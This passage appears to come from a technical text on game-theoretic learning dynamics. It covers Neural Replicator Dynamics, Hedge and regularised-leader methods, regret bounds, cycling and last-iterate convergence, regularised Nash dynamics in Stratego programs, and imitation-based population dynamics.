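The Fisher information matrix has no inverse, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the policy unchanged. The natural gradient is therefore determined only up to such a constant, which does not affect the policy. Using the natural gradient removes the extra factor $x_i$ from the logit update and recovers the replicator equation.

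### Neural Replicator Dynamics

A large network makes the full natural gradient expensive, because the matrix has a row and a column for every parameter. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, proposed a cheaper algorithm, NeuRD, which makes the correction only at the softmax. If $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, the two updates are

$$\text{policy gradient:}\quad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\sum_i A_i\,\nabla_\theta x_i, \qquad \text{NeuRD:}\quad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\sum_i A_i\,\nabla_\theta \ell_i .$$

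The only change is to replace the gradient of the probability with the gradient of the logit, which takes one line of code. Hennes and colleagues derive this update by using the replicator equation to set a target for each logit and then moving the network's outputs towards those targets.

NeuRD is identical to Hedge and to a discrete-time replicator rule when there is one state, each action has its own logit and the payoffs of all actions are known. Hedge multiplies each action's weight by an exponential of its payoff. The result extends to sequential games such as poker through counterfactual regret minimisation, which runs a separate learner for each situation a player can distinguish. With a suitable step size, a player's regret over $T$ rounds then grows no faster than $\sqrt T$, and in two-player zero-sum games the average policies approach a Nash equilibrium. These guarantees apply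 only to tables of logits, so they do not cover neural networks.

One theorem shows that NeuRD uses the natural gradient at the softmax and the ordinary gradient in the rest of the network. Another states that the softmax policy gradient is itself a discrete approximation of the replicator equation. The construction takes one replicator step to obtain a target policy, then one gradient step to fit the logits to it. In a two-action game with small steps, where $x$ is the probability of one action, the fitting step covers only a fraction $2x(1-x)$ of the distance to the target. That fraction is half when the actions are equally likely and 2 per cent at $x=0.01$, so the learner does not follow the replicator equation, although the theorem is easy to read that way.

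Hennes and colleagues compare the softmax gradient with Hedge in matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1. The opponent follows a fixed schedule, playing heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner tries to match it and sees the payoff of every action in each round. Always playing tails would earn $0.2T$ over $T$ rounds. The softmax gradient's regret grew roughly with the square root of $T$, even with the step size tuned for each $T$, while Hedge's regret, and therefore NeuRD's, stayed nearly constant.

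They then gave the learner a third action that forfeits the round and always pays −1. Although this action is useless, adding it made the softmax gradient's regret grow in proportion to $T$, while Hedge's remained constant. By the time the opponent switches, the learner almost always plays heads. The logit for tails then rises slowly because its probability is tiny, and the logit for heads hardly falls because heads makes up almost the whole policy, which keeps its payoff close to the average. Forfeiting now pays as little as heads, and its logit barely moves, so it gains probability as the logit for heads falls. Hedge lowers the forfeit action's logit throughout.

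In the remaining experiments, both players learn. Most of these experiments measure NashConv, the sum of what each player could gain by switching alone to a best response. NashConv is zero at a Nash equilibrium.

- **Rock-paper-scissors.** In a version with unequal payoffs, Hennes and colleagues followed 100 runs from random starting policies. NeuRD's average policy approached the equilibrium, while the softmax gradient's stopped improving some distance away. In another test the payoff for rock against scissors changed every 1,000 iterations, starting at 20, where the equilibrium plays paper 91 per cent of the time. NeuRD's NashConv fell in every phase, but the softmax gradient again reached a plateau.
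- **Leduc poker with tables.** This small poker game has 936 situations that a player can distinguish. Both methods updated every situation in every iteration, with the same nine step sizes, and differed only in whether the policy scaled the logit update. NeuRD came closer to equilibrium, and did so faster.
- **Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Goofspiel with neural networks.** Kuhn poker has 12 such situations, and the version of Goofspiel, a bidding game with five cards, has 2,124. Each method trained 40 randomly initialised networks. The rewards changed sign every 330,000 iterations, and the policies carried over from one phase to the next. NeuRD converged faster and finished with a lower NashConv in all three games. It was also less sensitive to the strength of the entropy regularisation, a reward adjustment that both methods used to make the current policy settle.

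These results support using NeuRD when the best action keeps changing, as Hennes and colleagues intended. But the games are small, and the reward reversals test adaptation more harshly than ordinary self-play does. NeuRD's logits can also grow without limit, so the implementation stops updates that would push them past a threshold. The softmax gradient has less need for this safeguard.

### The cost of sampling

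An agent that sees only the reward of the action it took must correct for how often it takes each action, normally by dividing the return by that action's probability. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, show that this division cancels in the softmax gradient, which already contains the action's probability as a factor, but remains in NeuRD, which has removed that factor. When the agent takes an action with a probability of 0.01, NeuRD multiplies the return by 100. The update is still right on average, but its variance is much higher. Frequency-adjusted Q-learning has the same problem.

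Their remedy, capped implicit exploration, divides by

$$\min\{1,\; x_i + \eta\}$$

instead of $x_i$. Setting $\eta$ to 0 gives NeuRD, and setting it to 1 gives an update close to the softmax gradient. With $\eta = 0.05$, the multiplier for an action of probability 0.01 drops from 100 to about 17, but the estimated value of that action then averages only a sixth of its true value. Morrill and colleagues define all returns as zero or negative, so the error makes rare actions look better than they are and encourages exploration. They prove that, in a setting where the agent sees only the payoff of its chosen policy, regret still grows no faster than about $\sqrt T$ with high probability if $\eta$ shrinks at a suitable rate and the underlying algorithm has a bound of that order.

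Their experiments were less encouraging. They ran the method 20 times for 300,000 steps on each of two single-agent tasks, using the learning rates that worked best for the softmax gradient. In a ball-catching task, NeuRD was clearly less reliable without the correction and nearly matched the softmax gradient at $\eta = 1$. In balancing a pole on a cart, it did substantially worse than the softmax gradient at every setting. Neither task has opponents whose behaviour changes, so the experiments measure how much NeuRD's noise hurts performance but don't test its main advantage.

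NeuRD has since been used in a much larger game, the board game Stratego. DeepMind's program DeepNash, which reached expert human level at Stratego in 2022, trains with the NeuRD update and a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which it replaces periodically. The penalty makes the policies settle in cases where the replicator equation alone would keep them cycling.

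## Multiplicative weights and regularised leaders

Hedge, which adapted to a changing opponent better than the softmax policy gradient did, belongs to a family of algorithms called multiplicative weights. A Hedge learner keeps a positive weight for each action and chooses actions in proportion to their weights. After each round it multiplies the weight of action $i$ by $e^{\alpha f_i}$, where $f_i$ is the payoff that action would have earned against the opponent's current policy. The policy therefore changes by

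$$x_i \;\leftarrow\; \frac{x_i\,e^{\alpha f_i}}{\sum_j x_j\,e^{\alpha f_j}} .$$

The same formula describes a population with separate generations in which each individual of type $i$ leaves $e^{\alpha f_i}$ offspring, so Hedge is a discrete-time replicator rule at any step size. The linear version of multiplicative weights differs only in that each individual leaves $1+\alpha f_i$ offspring.

Suppose the learner is the first player in matching pennies and uses $\alpha = \ln 2$, so that a payoff of 1 doubles a weight. Both weights start at 1. If the opponent shows heads, the weights become 2 and 1, and the probability of heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the opponent shows heads again, the weights become 4 and 1, and the probability rises to 4/5. A population that starts with 100 heads-players and 100 tails-players has the same shares after one and two generations if each heads-player leaves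 two offspring and each tails-player leaves one. If the opponent had shown tails the second time, the weights would have been 2 and 2, and the probability would have returned to 1/2. The probabilities depend only on each action's total payoff, not on the order in which the payoffs arrived.

### Following the regularised leader

This suggests a more general recipe. The learner keeps a running total $y_i$ of each action's payoff and plays the policy $p$ that maximises

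$$\sum_i p_i\,y_i - h(p).$$

Without the penalty $h$, the learner would always play the action with the highest total (the leader) and might switch abruptly whenever the lead changed. A strictly convex penalty makes the choice change smoothly. This method is called follow-the-regularised-leader.

If the penalty is the entropy term $h(p)=\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, which is lowest when the policy is uniform, the learner's policy is a softmax of the totals. At the maximum, moving a little probability between actions must gain nothing, so $y_i-\ln p_i$ is the same for every action and $p_i$ is proportional to $e^{y_i}$. In continuous time $\dot y_i=f_i$, and differentiating the softmax, as for the Q-learner, gives the replicator equation. This equation has no entropy term because the learner does not discount past payoffs. Weakening the penalty therefore has a milder effect than lowering a Q-learner's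 temperature. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm point out that weakening the penalty changes the speed of learning but not the rest points.

A squared penalty, $h(p)=\tfrac12\sum_i p_i^2$, leads to a different equation. Now $y_i-p_i$ must be equal across all the actions in use, so $p_i=\max(y_i+\mu,0)$, with $\mu$ chosen to make the probabilities add up to one. As long as the set $S$ of actions in use stays the same,

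$$\dot x_i = f_i-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}f_j \quad (i\in S),$$

and the other probabilities stay at zero. These are the projection dynamics. An action can now drop out completely, but its total keeps changing while it is out of use, and it returns if the total recovers.

Suppose action 1 pays 1 more than action 2 for five units of time and 1 less thereafter, and the learner starts at even odds. With the squared penalty, the learner drops action 2 at time 1 and brings it back only at time 9, when action 1's lead in total payoff has shrunk from 5 to 1. With the entropy penalty, the probability of action 1 peaks at 99.3 per cent at time 5 and falls to 73 per cent by time 9. Both learners return to even odds at time 10, when the total payoffs are equal. Infinitesimal gradient ascent, which stores only the current policy, would start moving back towards action 2 at time 5.

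An analyst therefore can't tell from the current policy when a dropped action will return, and has to track the totals as well. Sampling is also harder, because the learner gets no data on actions it never takes. However, Mertikopoulos and Sandholm show that the squared penalty eliminates strictly dominated actions (those that always earn less than some alternative) in finite time, whereas under the replicator equation their probabilities only decay exponentially.

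### What low regret guarantees

These algorithms come from online learning, where the usual measure of success is regret, the payoff of the best single action in hindsight minus the payoff obtained. For the replicator equation, a bound takes one line. Dividing the equation by $x_i$ and integrating from 0 to $T$ gives

$$\int_0^T (f_i-\bar f)\,dt = \ln x_i(T)-\ln x_i(0) \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{x_i(0)},$$

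where $\bar f$ is the policy's expected payoff. The left-hand side is the regret for not having always played action $i$. A learner that starts from a uniform policy over $n$ actions therefore never accumulates more than $\ln n$ of regret, whatever the opponent does. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, prove the corresponding result for other penalties.

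In a two-player zero-sum game, low average regret for both players brings their time-averaged policies close to a Nash equilibrium. A player's average regret is the difference between what its best action would have earned against the opponent's average policy and what the player earned on average. Adding the two regrets cancels the earned payoffs, because one player's gain is the other's loss. The sum therefore equals the NashConv of the two average policies, which is the total the players could gain by switching to best responses, so NashConv goes to zero if the average regrets do.

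In other games the guarantee is much weaker. Low regret only brings the overall record of play close to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution over joint actions under which no player would gain by committing in advance to a single action. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite a result by Viossat and Zapechelnyuk that such a distribution can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions. Even in zero-sum games, the guarantee covers only averages, so the players' current policies may never settle.

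### Why the policies cycle

In matching pennies under the replicator equation, they never do. They follow the closed loops described earlier, because

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\big[x(1-x)\,y(1-y)\big] = (1-2x)(2y-1)+(1-2y)(1-2x)=0 .$$

The product $x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$ is therefore constant. Since it is largest at the equilibrium and zero at the edge, players who start in between can reach neither. The log-odds $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$ change at rate $2y-1$ and return to their starting value after one full circuit, so the average of $y$ over the circuit is one half. The same argument applies to $x$.

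If the players start at $x=0.8$ and $y=0.5$, the NashConv of their current policies stays between 0.30 and 0.45 forever, while the NashConv of their average policies is at most $2.3/T$. After a long training run, the average policies are therefore much less exploitable than the final ones, which matters when an engineer chooses which to deploy.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues extend the result to every two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which all actions have positive probability. For almost every starting point, the policies return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often. This property is called Poincaré recurrence, and it holds for any penalty that satisfies mild conditions, even if the players use different ones. The proof has three steps:

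1. Describe each player by the differences between its actions' total payoffs. These change at rates that depend only on the other player's policy, so a region of starting points keeps its volume as it moves. (In the Q-learning equation, forgetting made such regions shrink.)
2. Find a constant of motion that keeps the differences bounded. For the entropy penalty this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the equilibrium to the current policies, $\sum_i x_i^*\ln(x_i^*/x_i)$ added over both players. In matching pennies it is a function of the product above.
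3. Apply Poincaré's theorem that a bounded, volume-preserving flow is recurrent.

Recurrence also holds in networks of zero-sum games that have an equilibrium using every action. If a two-player zero-sum game has no such equilibrium, the players gradually abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses and keep cycling among the rest. They converge only if the game has a unique equilibrium and it is pure.

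### Fixed steps spiral outward

Hedge moves in jumps, and in matching pennies every jump leads away from the equilibrium. Let $u$ and $v$ be the players' log-odds of heads. The quantity $-\ln[x(1-x)]$ is a strictly convex function of $u$ with slope $2x-1$, and likewise for $y$ and $v$. One round changes $u$ by $\alpha(2y-1)$ and $v$ by $\alpha(1-2x)$. A convex function lies above its tangent, so the sum of the two quantities rises by more than

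$$\alpha(2x-1)(2y-1)+\alpha(2y-1)(1-2x)=0$$

unless both players are already at even odds. The product $x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$ therefore falls in every round, even though nothing in the process is random. Near the centre, a circuit multiplies the distance from equilibrium by about $e^{\pi\alpha/2}$, which is 1.17 for a step size of 0.1 and 1.016 for 0.01. Smaller steps only delay the drift.

Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that Hedge moves away from fully mixed equilibria and towards the boundary in zero-sum games generally, including with some decreasing step sizes. Cheung independently proved this for fixed steps in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*. Cheung also showed that if a two-player game has a single equilibrium and it is fully mixed, then for small enough steps at least two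 action probabilities keep falling below any given threshold and recovering above a fixed level, so the learners never settle. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds the same drift to the boundary when players learn from sampled actions.

Averages behave better, but a fixed step size $\alpha$ also limits what can be guaranteed about them. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the standard bound that Cheung uses says that average regret after $T$ rounds is at most $2\alpha + C/(\alpha T)$, where $C$ depends on the starting policy. If $\alpha$ is fixed, the first term does not shrink as $T$ grows. A learner that knows $T$ in advance can balance the two terms with a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, which gives average regret of order $1/\sqrt T$.

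### Optimistic updates

Policies stored as tables of probabilities are easy to average, but policies represented by neural networks are harder, because averaging two networks' parameters does not usually average their policies. Researchers have therefore looked for algorithms whose current policies converge, a property called last-iterate convergence.

Optimistic multiplicative weights changes a single term. In place of the latest payoff $f_i^{(t)}$, it uses

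$$2f_i^{(t)}-f_i^{(t-1)} = f_i^{(t)} + \big(f_i^{(t)}-f_i^{(t-1)}\big),$$

which assumes that the most recent change in payoffs will continue. In matching pennies each player then reacts to where the opponent is heading, and this cancels the outward drift and reverses it. For small steps, each circuit near the centre multiplies the distance from equilibrium by about $e^{-\pi\alpha/2}$. With a step size of 0.1 the distance shrinks by 15 per cent per circuit, where plain Hedge increases it by 17 per cent.

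*Last-Iterate Convergence* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) gave the first proof that the policies converge in zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium. Later work established an exponential rate but also found games in which convergence is arbitrarily slow. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) traces the slowness to equilibria near the edge of the policy space. Near the edge, large changes in the payoff totals barely alter a policy's probabilities, so each round makes very little progress. If $\delta$ is the smallest probability in a fully mixed equilibrium, the number of rounds needed grows exponentially in $1/\delta$, and a matching lower bound shows that better analysis cannot remove this dependence.

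How slow this is in practice depends on the measure. For any finite number of rounds, Lazarsfeld and colleagues construct games in which no policy up to that point is close to the equilibrium in KL divergence. Yet in games where each player has two actions, the best policy pair after $T$ rounds has a NashConv of order $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, however small $\delta$ is, so a policy can be far from the equilibrium and still be hard to exploit. The assumption of a unique equilibrium is also a limitation. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) notes that games built from human preferences typically have infinitely many equilibria.

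*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) modifies any algorithm whose average policies converge so that the current policies converge too. Each player plays the running average of the original algorithm's policies, but updates that algorithm with the payoffs it would have received against the opponent's latest unaveraged policy. Payoffs are linear in the opponent's policy, so the player can calculate these from the payoffs against two successive averages. The error falls like $1/T$ when players see every action's payoff.

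Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Harder Path* that when players see only their own rewards and do not communicate, their current policies can approach equilibrium no faster than $T^{-1/4}$ over $T$ rounds, compared with $T^{-1/2}$ for their average policies. They also give two algorithms that achieve the $T^{-1/4}$ rate up to logarithmic factors. At these rates, getting ten times closer to equilibrium takes 100 times as many rounds for the average policy and 10,000 times as many for the current one.

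### Re-centring the penalty

Another repair adds a force that pulls the policies inwards. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, subtract $\eta\ln(x_i/\mu_i)$ from a player's reward for action $i$, where $\mu$ is a fixed reference policy and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The opponent receives the same amount, which keeps the game zero-sum. In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and 0, the replicator equation for the modified game is

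$$\dot u = (2y-1)-\eta\,(u-u_\mu), \qquad \dot v=(1-2x)-\eta\,(v-v_\mu),$$

where $u_\mu$ and $v_\mu$ are the log-odds of the two reference policies. With uniform references, this is the Q-learning equation at temperature $\eta$, apart from the unit of time. The KL divergence from the modified game's equilibrium to the current policies shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\eta t}$, so the players converge, but generally to the wrong point.

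The remedy is to repeat the process, each time using the policies just reached as the new references. Perolat and colleagues prove that each repetition reduces the KL divergence from the true equilibrium by at least the divergence between the new policies and the old ones. The sequence of policies therefore converges to a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

DeepMind's Stratego program DeepNash uses this method, called regularised Nash dynamics. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it on matching pennies with $\eta=0.2$ and reference strategies that choose heads 99.9 per cent of the time. After the first round of learning, the players choose heads 89.6 and 26.3 per cent of the time. Solving for the next two rest points with payoffs of 1 and −1 gives about 47 and 39 per cent, then 48 and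 50 per cent.

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. DeepNash learned the game entirely by playing against itself. Because a softmax never gives an action zero probability, a separate step was needed to remove very unlikely moves, which had been causing occasional blunders. In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches on the Gravon games site and placed third in both the yearly and the all-time rankings. It also won more than 97 per cent of its games against existing Stratego programs. These results don't measure how close its policy was to equilibrium. The convergence proof covers exact replicator dynamics, not a neural network trained on samples, and computing a best response to measure the program's exploitability was infeasible.

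In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues describe Ataraxos, which has overtaken DeepNash. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Training cost a few thousand dollars, while earlier industrial efforts cost millions. Ataraxos starts with strong regularisation and large updates and reduces both during training, so that the regularisation can always damp the cycles.

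The matching pennies equations show why the two should shrink together. With uniform references and discrete steps of size $\alpha$, the policies spiral inwards near the centre only if

$$\alpha < \frac{2\eta}{\eta^2+\tfrac14},$$

which is about $8\eta$ when $\eta$ is small. A penalty of 0.01 therefore requires a step size below about 0.08. Ataraxos also searches ahead during play and trains on a very fast simulator, so its success cannot be credited to this schedule alone.

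Agents can sometimes play strongly without such a repair. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used plain policy-gradient self-play to train an agent for a real-time strategy game with hidden information. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The agent still played consistently better with a moving average of its network's parameters than with the latest parameters, even though averaging parameters lacks the guarantee that comes with averaging policies.

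## Imitation between agents

In the algorithms so far, each agent learns from its own rewards. Agents can also learn by copying one another. They may copy a single action or, in population-based training, the weights of a whole network. When agents copy actions, the $x_i$ in the replicator equation are again shares of a population, as in Taylor and Jonker's model, but a share grows because agents switch to that action rather than because they reproduce.

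### From copying to the equation

Suppose each agent in a large population uses one action at a time and gets a chance to switch at random moments. The rule it follows at those moments is its revision protocol. Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, writes a protocol as a table of rates $\rho_{ij}$, the rate at which an agent using action $i$ switches to action $j$. The share using action $i$ gains agents from the other actions and loses agents to them:

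$$\dot x_i = \sum_j x_j\,\rho_{ji} - x_i\sum_j \rho_{ij}.$$

Under pairwise proportional imitation, which Dirk Helbing and Karl Schlag introduced in the 1990s, the agent picks another agent at random and compares payoffs. If the other agent did better, it copies that agent's action with a probability proportional to the difference. Otherwise it changes nothing. Since it meets a user of action $j$ with probability $x_j$,

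$$\rho_{ij} = x_j\,[\,f_j - f_i\,]_+ ,$$

where $[a]_+$ is $a$ if $a$ is positive and 0 otherwise. If action $i$ pays more than action $j$, agents move from $j$ to $i$ at the rate $x_i x_j (f_i - f_j)$ and nobody moves the other way. If it pays less, the flow reverses. In both cases the net flow from $j$ to $i$ is the product of the two shares times the payoff difference. Adding up the flows gives

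$$\dot x_i = x_i\sum_j x_j\,(f_i - f_j) = x_i\,[\,f_i - \bar f\,],$$

because the shares sum to one. When half the population cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, the net flow into cooperation is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times (1.5 - 3) = -0.375$, the same rate as in the reproduction model.

### Other copying rules

Agents don't need to see both payoffs. A dissatisfied agent looks only at its own payoff and is more likely to copy a random agent when that payoff is low, switching from strategy $i$ to strategy $j$ at the rate $x_j(K - f_i)$. An agent that imitates success looks only at the other agent's payoff and switches at the rate $x_j(K + f_j)$. The constant $K$ keeps the rates positive and cancels from the net flow, so both rules again give the replicator equation. They differ in how much agents switch, for example in the prisoner's dilemma when cooperators and defectors are equally common.

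| Rule | Cooperators who switch | Defectors who switch | Net change in cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise proportional imitation | 0.375 | 0 | −0.375 |
| Dissatisfaction, $K=6$ | 1.125 | 0.75 | −0.375 |
| Imitation of success, $K=1$ | 1 | 0.625 | −0.375 |

In a finite population, the variance of the noise is proportional to the total amount of switching, so the dissatisfaction rule here has five times the variance of proportional imitation. Sandholm shows that if agents instead keep sampling others until they accept one, accepting each with a probability proportional to its payoff, the population follows Maynard Smith's version of the replicator equation, which also describes Roth–Erev learners.

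### The Fermi rule

Many models of finite populations use a smoother rule. In the version by Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, two randomly chosen agents compare payoffs, and the one using $i$ adopts the other's action $j$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(f_j-f_i)}} .$$

This is a softmax over the two payoffs, and the intensity of selection $\beta$ is an inverse temperature. Agents with equal payoffs copy each other half the time, and an agent sometimes copies one that did worse. Subtracting the flow in one direction from the flow in the other gives a net flow from $j$ to $i$ of

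$$x_i x_j \tanh\!\Big[\frac{\beta}{2}(f_i-f_j)\Big].$$

For small differences, the hyperbolic tangent nearly equals its argument, so the flow follows the replicator equation at $\beta/2$ times its usual speed. For large differences, the tangent levels off at 1. The next table compares the two flows for $\beta = 1$ and equal shares.

| Payoff difference | Chance of copying the better action | Chance of copying the worse action | Net flow, Fermi | Net flow, replicator |
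|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.25 | 0.63 |

With one population and two actions, the levelling off changes only the speed of the dynamics, but with three actions it can also change their direction. Suppose that 60 per cent of agents earn 0, 20 per cent earn 2 and 20 per cent earn 10. The average is 2.4, so the action earning 2 becomes less common under the replicator equation. Under the Fermi rule with $\beta=1$ it becomes more common, because its users earn more than 60 per cent of agents and less than only 20 per cent, and the size of the payoff gap has little effect on the probability of imitation.

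*Universality of weak selection* (2010) examines general copying functions of the payoff difference. Any smooth, increasing function is nearly linear close to zero, so the replicator equation is a good first approximation when payoffs only weakly affect copying. If the function is exactly linear, no approximation is needed, and *Coevolutionary Dynamics* derives the standard replicator equation from such a rule.

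### Why copy in proportion?

In *Why Imitate, and If So, How?*, Schlag (1998) asked which rule an agent should use to choose actions if it knows very little. All agents choose from the same actions, whose rewards are random and lie in a known range, here 0 to 1. After each round, an agent sees the action and reward of one other agent, and any two agents are equally likely to observe each other. The agent forgets earlier rounds and must use the same rule whatever the reward distributions.

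Schlag's criterion requires that an agent's expected payoff never fall from one round to the next, for any reward distributions and any current mix of actions. The expectation is calculated for a newcomer who replaces a randomly chosen agent. The agent treats every round as if it had just arrived and ignores how its choices affect later rounds. Schlag (1996), the working-paper version, shows that a rule meets this criterion exactly when it never lowers the population's expected average payoff if everyone uses it.

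Such a rule must satisfy two conditions. The agent may switch only to the action it has just observed, since any other action might be the worst available. And if $s(r,r')$ is the probability that an agent with reward $r$ copies one with reward $r'$, then for each pair of actions

$$s(r,r') - s(r',r) = \sigma\,(r'-r),$$

with a constant $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. The difference has to be linear because agents see single rewards, while the criterion concerns expected ones. Börgers, Morales and Sarin found a similar restriction for individual learners, which is why both kinds of learning lead to the same equation.

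The natural rule "copy whoever did better" can spread the action with the lower average payoff. Suppose a safe action always pays 0.3, while a risky one pays 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. The risky action is better on average, but when users of the two actions meet, the safe one does better 60 per cent of the time, so the population drifts towards it. Proportional imitation moves agents to the risky action with probability $0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.28$ and away from it with probability $0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$. The difference of 0.10 equals the difference in expected payoffs. The Fermi rule, like the first rule, favours the safe action if agents compare single rewards and $\beta$ is 10, but not if $\beta$ is 1.

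Rules with $\sigma = 1$ produce the largest expected improvement in every situation. One is a dissatisfaction rule, under which an agent copies with probability 1 minus its own reward. Schlag prefers proportional imitation because it is the only one of these rules under which an agent never copies another with a worse reward. It also involves the least switching and the least variance in the next round's average payoff.

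The result depends heavily on what agents can observe. If they could see expected payoffs, copying whoever did better would be the best rule. If they see two other agents instead of one, Schlag reports that no single rule is best in every situation. As with individual learners, the guarantee assumes that the environment does not change. Schlag extends it to two populations that play against each other, but only for a round in which the opponents do not change their actions.

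When the whole population revises at once, the process follows a discrete version of the replicator equation, with a step size that depends on the copying probability. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos found that large steps can make this version unstable or even chaotic for some positions of the equilibrium, while other equilibria attract the population at every permitted step size. Schlag's rule avoids this instability in the one-population, two-action games they study, because a copying probability cannot exceed 1, which limits the step to at most a quarter of the size needed to destabilise the equilibrium. When two populations play matching pennies, however, any simultaneous step moves them away from the equilibrium.

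### How a population differs from a learner

An action that nobody uses cannot spread by copying, so a group of imitators can find, at most, the best of the actions it started with. In a finite population, an action disappears permanently if its last user copies someone else. A Cross learner's probabilities can approach zero, but with a small step size they do not reach it in a finite time. Under imitation, any state in which everyone uses the same action is a rest point, even universal cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. A single defector can upset that state, but copying alone cannot produce a defector.

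The equation also describes the population, not any particular agent. Suppose two actions earn the same average payoff when half the population uses each. If agents compare average payoffs, those using proportional imitation stop switching and keep the action they have. Under the dissatisfaction rule, agents keep switching actions. The equation predicts constant shares in both cases, so it does not imply that any agent randomises. For a single learner, $x = 0.5$ means that the agent picks each action half the time.

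Small populations add random drift. For the Fermi rule with two actions, Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco obtain

$$\dot x = x(1-x)\tanh\!\Big[\frac{\beta g}{2}\Big] + \sqrt{\frac{x(1-x)}{N}}\;\xi ,$$

where $g$ is the payoff gap, $N$ is the number of agents, $\xi$ is random noise of unit variance, and one unit of time contains $N$ encounters. With 100 agents, even shares and $\beta g = 0.1$, selection shifts the share by about 0.012 in one unit of time, while the noise typically shifts it by 0.05. With 10,000 agents the noise falls to 0.005.

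This noise eventually leaves only one action in use, even when all actions have the same payoff. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) shows that, with equal payoffs, an action with $j$ users out of $N$ takes over with probability $j/N$. Where the equation predicts that two actions will coexist, the average time until one of them takes over grows exponentially with $N$. The ranking method in *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) builds on the probability that a rare new action takes over such a population.

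### Mutation and innovation

Random experiments bring lost actions back. If each agent also abandons its action at rate $u$ and picks one of the $n$ actions at random, the equation becomes

$$\dot x_i = x_i\,[\,f_i - \bar f\,] + u\Big(\frac1n - x_i\Big).$$

In the prisoner's dilemma with $u = 0.1$, cooperation settles at about 4.6 per cent instead of vanishing. Mutation reintroduces an absent action at the rate $u/n$, whereas the entropy term in the Q-learning equation is zero for such an action.

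Whether a finite population stays near the new rest point depends on its size. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2006), in *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations*, studied a model in which offspring replace random individuals and sometimes mutate. When payoffs have no effect, the critical mutation rate is $1/(d+N)$ for $d$ strategies and $N$ individuals. Below this rate, nearly everyone uses the same strategy most of the time, while above it the strategies usually coexist. With two strategies and 100 individuals, the critical rate is about 1 per cent, or roughly one mutation per generation. In one of their prisoner's dilemmas, the most likely state for 10,000 individuals was the equation's rest point, with about 14 per cent cooperators. For 50 individuals with the same mutation rate, the most likely state was universal defection.

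Agents can also innovate deliberately. Under the Smith dynamic, an agent picks a candidate from all actions, including unused ones, and switches with a probability proportional to the gain. The protocol is $\rho_{ij} = [f_j - f_i]_+$, which is proportional imitation without the factor $x_j$. The best action gains users whenever anyone uses a worse one, so the only rest points are Nash equilibria. Sandholm shows that the Smith dynamic converges to the equilibrium in standard rock-paper-scissors, where the replicator equation gives closed loops. Real people seem to combine copying and innovation. Schlag cites an experiment by Marcin Malawski in which over 30 per cent of participants switched to actions other than the one they had just observed.

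A drawback of innovation is that it can sustain a strictly dominated action indefinitely. Agents throughout the population switch to a rare action that is nearly the best, so its number of users grows proportionally faster than that of a slightly better but common action. Copying one randomly met agent gives rare actions no such advantage, and if agents are more likely to copy actions with higher payoffs, dominated actions always die out.

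*Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2022) shows that this safeguard depends on how agents choose whom to copy. Suppose an agent meets three others, lists the different actions they use and considers each listed action with equal probability. If there are only two actions, one with a 10 per cent share is then considered 13.6 per cent of the time. When agents act on dissatisfaction or on others' success, such a bias towards rare actions can preserve a slightly dominated action, even with only two actions. When agents compare payoffs directly, a dominated action can still survive if the population keeps cycling, as it did in the paper's simulations of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action, a slightly worse copy of scissors.

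## Predicting what learners settle on

An analyst who knows which equation a learning rule follows can use general theorems to predict much of the outcome before running any simulation. For the replicator equation, these theorems show which actions must disappear and which equilibria attract nearby policies, but exploration changes each of these results.

### Dominated actions

Dividing the replicator equation for action $i$ by $x_i$ and subtracting the same expression for action $j$ removes the average payoff:

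$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{x_i}{x_j} = f_i - f_j .$$

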